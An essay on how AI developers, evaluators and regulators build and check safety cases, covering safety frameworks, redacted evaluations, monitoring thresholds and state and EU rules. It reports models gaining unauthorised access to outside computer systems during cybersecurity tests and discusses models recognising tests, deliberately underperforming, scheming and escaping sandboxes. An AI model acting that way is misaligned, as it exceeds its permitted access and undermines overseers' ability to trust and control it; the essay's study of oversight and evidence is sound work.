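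The conclusions are narrow, however. One proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, a type of processor, can't crash with a memory error if they run a single thread (do one thing at a time) and their input is no larger than a set size. The proof covers every input within those bounds, which no amount of testing could do. It doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads, or wrong answers from programs that don't crash.

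A developer who cites the proof therefore needs different background beliefs, such as that real inputs stay within the size limit and that memory errors are what users need protection from. Somebody has to read the statement that Claude proved and compare it with what the users need. Bloomfield and Rushby would expect problems at this step, because they trace the failures of modern aircraft to badly validated requirements and never to faulty verification.

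The proofs are also about conventional software, not the AI model that wrote them. Programmers can define a memory error precisely, but nobody has precisely defined what it would mean for a model never to mislead its user. Some researchers hope to extend proof to AI systems with a formal safety specification, a model of the world, and a verifier. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the idea but find that it explicitly covers only three of their eight steps. It omits hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall assurance case, which they consider the most difficult and failure-prone.

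### Why evidence of danger is different

One genuine example proves that a model sometimes cheats, even if it comes from a strange scenario in an unrepresentative test. The claim that a model will rarely cheat is harder to support because it covers every task the model might be given, so a developer also has to worry about the tasks that nobody tested.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a mistake in setting up the test environment had given the models internet access. The evaluators had also deliberately switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. An assessor can conclude that the models were capable of such actions and would sometimes take them, even without knowing how well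 the tests represented ordinary use.

The three incidents don't by themselves show that the released models are dangerous, because customers get those models with the safeguards on. To conclude that the models are dangerous, an assessor must also believe that the safeguards would have failed to prevent the same actions, or that somebody could remove them. The incidents also don't show how often such things happen.

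The same doubts can apply to good and bad results, but they work in opposite directions:

| Doubt | After a result showing safety | After a result showing danger |
|---|---|---|
| The test was unlike real use. | Real tasks may offer temptations that the test lacked. | The conditions may never arise for customers. |
| The graders made mistakes. | They may have missed misbehaviour. | They may have flagged honest work. |
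| The model recognised the test. | It may have behaved better than usual. | It may have thought that nothing it did was real. |
| The released system is different. | A later version may be worse. | Safeguards may block the behaviour. |

An assessor can often settle the doubts in the last column by investigating an event. They can read the transcript, confirm that the intrusion happened, and repeat the test with the safeguards on. Doubts about a safety result concern things that didn't happen or that nobody saw, so there may be no event to investigate.

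A developer needs more evidence to show that a problem is fixed than to show that it exists. One incident was enough to show that the old model would break into a computer system, but a single clean run of the same test is very weak evidence that the retrained model won't do so in use. The developer also needs reasons to believe that the model hasn't simply learned to recognise the test.

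## Safety cases for frontier AI and who can check their evidence

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, and the company wanted stronger safeguards. Six weeks later, OpenAI published guidelines on what staff should have to show before such a run continues.

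### What OpenAI offers as evidence

According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that being as rigorous about an AI model as about an aircraft or a reactor is hard, because each new level of capability adds complexity.

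Bu Shuqing (2026), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the material that the documentation should cover:

- **Training:** automated and human reviews of the training data, repairs to tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and checks on whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment:** continual attempts to break the security of the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model works, and tamper-proof records of what agents did in training, tests and internal use.
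- **Monitoring:** alerts from a system that watches for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run stops automatically.

Most of these are activities and records. Staff could complete all of them and still find that the model tries to escape every week. Bu reports no pass mark, such as a maximum number of alerts. The monitoring system should have high recall, which means catching most of the misbehaviour it is meant to catch, but engineers can measure recall only on misbehaviour they already know about.

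The guidelines are stricter about objections. Another member of staff must write a dissenting report that covers any flaws in the safety case and gives a separate view of the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check that the case is valid. The company should also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if somebody discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

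In the NASA procedure, authors only imagine an opponent. A real opponent is much better, but here the opponent works for the company that wants the run to continue. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. One of the three had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. This is one side's account of a dispute, but an auditor could look for evidence, for instance by counting the runs the company has changed because of a dissenting report.

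OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability. An internal group reviews whether the safeguards do this, and the company's leadership decides. The framework specifies who judges the evidence but not how strong it has to be.

### Thresholds without reasons

OpenAI is one of twelve companies that published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. These are policies on how a company will identify and manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a percentage, the supporting passages, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. For example,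 on having a dedicated risk executive, Anthropic scored 75% because it described a similar position in detail. Three companies scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail, and the median across all twelve was zero.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion:

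| Area | Median score | Score with every company's best commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The last row matters most for evidence because it covers how much risk a company will accept and how it would know whether it had stayed within that limit. Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they would find much less to copy on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may still be under development.

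They want each framework to pair a threshold for danger with a threshold for safeguards, and to explain why meeting the second keeps the risk tolerable. In a hypothetical case, a company promises that if a model can guide a beginner through a cyberattack, its filters will stop 99% of requests for such help. With a million requests a year, 10,000 would get through. To judge whether 99% is enough, a reader needs to know how much harm the company is willing to risk and needs evidence about how many of those 10,000 would lead to serious harm. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating the risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

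These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement. A company may have better evidence than it publishes, or may ignore its own framework, but outsiders who want to hold it to that framework can rely only on the written promises. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so each could lower its standards if the others did.

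### Confidence in a small part of a case

A company that writes a full safety case still has to decide how sure it needs to be of the conclusion. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried out Assurance 2.0 on a published template for an "inability" argument, in which a model is considered safe because it lacks the skills to do serious harm. Other safety cases are based on the claim that safeguards would control a capable model, or that the model can be trusted. The template's top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", supported by the subclaims that the system would not make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

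Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of this argument with seven parts, all of which had to be true. They calculated that an assessor must be 99.3% confident in each part to be 95% confident in the whole fragment, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. By the same calculation, a case with 100 such parts would need about 99.95% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues expect even 99.3% to be very hard to reach, particularly for judgements about the future.

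The result is partly due to the formulas, which Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend for general use. Barrett and colleagues also caution that it applies to arguments in which every part must hold and the parts are independent. Several different lines of argument for the same claim could give a better result.

A developer could also make a weaker claim, such as that the chance of a cyberattack causing more than a stated amount of damage is below a stated percentage. It is easier to be confident in this than in the claim that a system poses no cyber risk. Executives would probably also find the weaker claim more useful, because they would know how much risk they are accepting.

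Someone still has to supply the starting figures. Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see one another's reasoning and then revise. They replaced the experts with language models. Other people can rerun the models and read their reasoning, which makes the figures easier to reproduce. Reproducible figures can still be inaccurate, and models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes.

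Barrett and colleagues found numbers hard to justify but thought that trying to produce them could improve a safety case. They recommend that developers bring in outsiders to look for flaws, and that developers prioritise doubts by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. They also point out that standards for cars and aircraft specify how much rigour a given level of risk requires, and that frontier AI has no such standard.

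Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, writes in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* that it may be much easier to gather enough evidence to satisfy an expert who spends a long time reviewing all of it than to write a thorough case that others can audit. He adds that someone might think there is an 80% chance that a model is not scheming, yet have no good way to find out whether it is. A developer in that position would have little evidence that would change if their opinion were wrong.

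### Whether AI developers have borrowed the method or only the name

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Ibrahim Habli and two colleagues at the University of York argue that research on frontier AI safety cases has drifted away from safety engineering. One of their examples is the template that Barrett and colleagues used, in which the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

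The missing argument would have to be long. If testers report that a model found no new kind of attack, an opponent could reply that they gave it too little time, that they wouldn't have recognised a new attack, or that the model deliberately did badly. The claim can also stop being true. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that models have now found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities, so the developers of those models would struggle to make this claim.

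Habli and his colleagues at York object most strongly to the timing of safety cases. *How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024), which helped introduce safety cases to AI developers, concentrates on deployment decisions. Habli and his colleagues reply that an aircraft is safe because of what engineers decided throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. They want developers to start the safety case before training and keep it up to date until they retire the system. They fear that a case that only justifies a finished model will become "paper safety", as Haddon-Cave called it after the loss of the Nimrod.

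OpenAI's guidelines partly answer this, because they apply during training. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because an engineer who thickens part of a wing can calculate how much stronger it will be, whereas a developer who changes a model's training usually has to test the model to learn the effect. No matter how early developers begin their safety cases, those cases will depend more on testing than an aircraft's does.

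*Safety cases for frontier AI* and Clymer and colleagues both justify using safety cases for AI by citing their use in other safety-critical industries. The York researchers also argue that if AI developers don't adopt those industries' techniques, that experience is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI. This is correct, but Habli's own 2021 review found little good evidence that safety cases work in those industries, so following established practice more closely would not give AI developers a proven method.

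Confirmation bias worries AI safety researchers too, but *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* also quotes Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Writing them made him notice, for example, that a problem can be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use.

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, doubts that the methods would work for advanced AI even if developers applied them properly. An engineer begins by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment, then states the conditions in which the system has to be safe. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the engineer becomes responsible for things nobody can control. Long argues that anyone who tries this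 with a highly capable AI system immediately meets unsolved scientific problems in "agent foundations", the theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals.

A safety case for an infusion pump can draw the system boundary around the casing and the tube, and the user's guide describes the operating conditions. OpenAI's unreleased model accessed systems outside the company's control, so a boundary around its test environment would have excluded some of the systems it could affect. Operating conditions are also hard to state for a model that customers can use for almost anything.

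Long's objection is convincing for claims about what a model is trying to do. It is weaker against claims that engineers can check without a theory of agents, such as the claim that the computers running the sandbox have no network connection. A developer could rest more of the safety case on claims like that. But the claim that no model could get out of the sandbox depends on how capable the model is, so it runs into the same unsolved problems.

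### Evidence that readers cannot inspect

In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. METR had seen internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up as well.

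METR could reason from the data, but readers have to reason from METR's word. Their argument is something like this:

- X: METR reports that it examined internal data and found that progress had roughly doubled in speed.
- B1: Anthropic showed METR all the important data, or a fair selection.
- B2: METR interpreted the data competently.
- B3: METR was free to publish conclusions that Anthropic disliked.
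- B4: Nothing in the redacted passages would lead a careful reader to a different conclusion.
- Therefore, probably, Y: Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Some evidence for B3 is that METR also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator anxious to please the company probably wouldn't have published that. Readers can judge B2 partly from METR's other work. They can't check B4 at all, and outside scientists who might interpret the data differently never get the chance to do so.

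So hidden evidence can support a public claim, as any expert's testimony can, but only as far as readers have reason to trust the expert. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers should, as far as possible, be able to judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves, though they must still trust evaluators not to lie. She works on METR's investigations and was writing before the November assessment. She adds that publishing the evidence would let competitors copy good safety practices, bring in scientists who gain less from rapid progress, and show which evaluators are good. She admits that redactions and limited time make complete openness impossible. When METR investigated an earlier incident involving OpenAI, for instance, it published its methods but not the prompts it had used.

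Cotra also thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify. She would rather have investigators produce new evidence than check a structured safety case. Somebody does have to collect the evidence before a safety case can be checked, but a written argument can help investigators decide what to collect by showing which premises lack support.

Companies have several reasons to withhold evidence. Publishing an unrepaired security flaw, or a reliable way of getting dangerous help from a model, could directly harm people. Publishing research methods could speed up other developers, which is dangerous if AI is already advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. But redacting those methods would also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision. Even when a company has an excellent reason to withhold a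 document, people who haven't read it are no more justified in believing the conclusion.

Companies in older industries rarely publish their safety cases either. But a nuclear regulator can read the whole case and refuse to let the reactor operate. METR can publish its opinion of Anthropic's models but has no power to stop Anthropic from training or releasing them.

Evaluators and companies could reduce the problem redactions cause without publishing secrets. For each redaction, the evaluator could state what kind of evidence is missing, which conclusions depend on it, and whether those conclusions would stand without it. A second evaluator could read the full version and report any disagreement. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, includes a similar request that companies let evaluators explain how their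 conclusions differ. The signatories also want evaluators to have full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings, and freedom to describe what access they had.

Anthropic has given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. In November, OpenAI chose four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that six Apollo evaluators were to spend four months inside OpenAI. In December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

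If Apollo later reports that it found nothing wrong, readers will need to know which parts of which models it examined. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies here, because having six people with desks at OpenAI provides no evidence about its models until they find something out and can report it.

### What the rules require

Several governments now require large developers to publish or submit some account of their safety work:

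| Rule | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
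| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar to California's | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | The EU AI Office, which receives frameworks from companies that sign a Code of Practice |
| US accord of September 2026, which is voluntary | Set up internal safety teams | Outside auditors |

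The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require such audits.

None of these rules appears to define evidence or state how much is enough. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but each developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes how it will judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Singer and colleagues explain that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and lets government bodies verify what they say. In their view, one purpose of the law is to generate evidence that legislators can use later.

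SB 53 allows a developer to redact what it publishes under the law to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic and METR could have followed the same rule voluntarily for the November assessment.

The fines may discourage companies from committing to the precise criteria that an assessor needs. According to Stelling and colleagues, it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. A company that promises "appropriate" testing can hardly break its promise, but one that commits to stopping if a model cheats in more than 1% of tests could be fined for continuing at 1.2%.

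The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a safety case. Companies that sign it must explain in detail why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. They must also make their evaluations reproducible and consider how well the results apply outside the test. These requirements address the quality of evidence and how it supports a claim, but each company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

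OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how its practices match the Californian and European rules. The framework's risk processes apply to models the company has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. OpenAI's September guidelines cover models still in training, when serious problems can already arise, as the August incident showed.

Under the US accord, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The first auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled which standards they should audit against, and would then have to decide for themselves what evidence to ask for.

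### Questions for an assessor

Suppose a company wants to continue a training run and cites four weeks of monitoring. The monitor raised 12 priority alerts, staff acknowledged all of them in time, and none turned out to be an escape attempt. The company claims that the model won't escape from its sandbox during the rest of the run. An assessor could ask:

- **What exactly did the company find?** "The monitor detected no escape attempts" is a safer statement than "there were no escape attempts".
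- **What else must be true for this to support the claim?** The monitor has to recognise methods of escape that nobody has seen before. The model also has to stay much as it was in those four weeks, although the purpose of the run is to change it.
- **Would the company have seen the same result if the claim were false?** Staff could plant simulated escape attempts and count how many the monitor catches.
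- **Who looked for reasons to doubt it?** The assessor should read the dissenting report and check whether the training team answered it with new evidence or only with reassurance.
- **What result would have stopped the run?** A limit of 15 alerts means little if the company chose it after counting 12.
- **What could the outside evaluators not see?** If they read the alerts but not a sample of the activity that the monitor ignored, they can't tell what it missed.
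- **What would make the evidence out of date?** A new security flaw, a new tool or a sudden improvement in the model's hacking skills might. Somebody has to watch for these and be able to pause the run.

The assessor would probably learn most from the planted attempts. If the monitor caught all 60, its miss rate for attempts of that kind would be no more than about 5%, with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. The company could publish that figure and a general description of the attempts without showing anyone how to get past the monitor.
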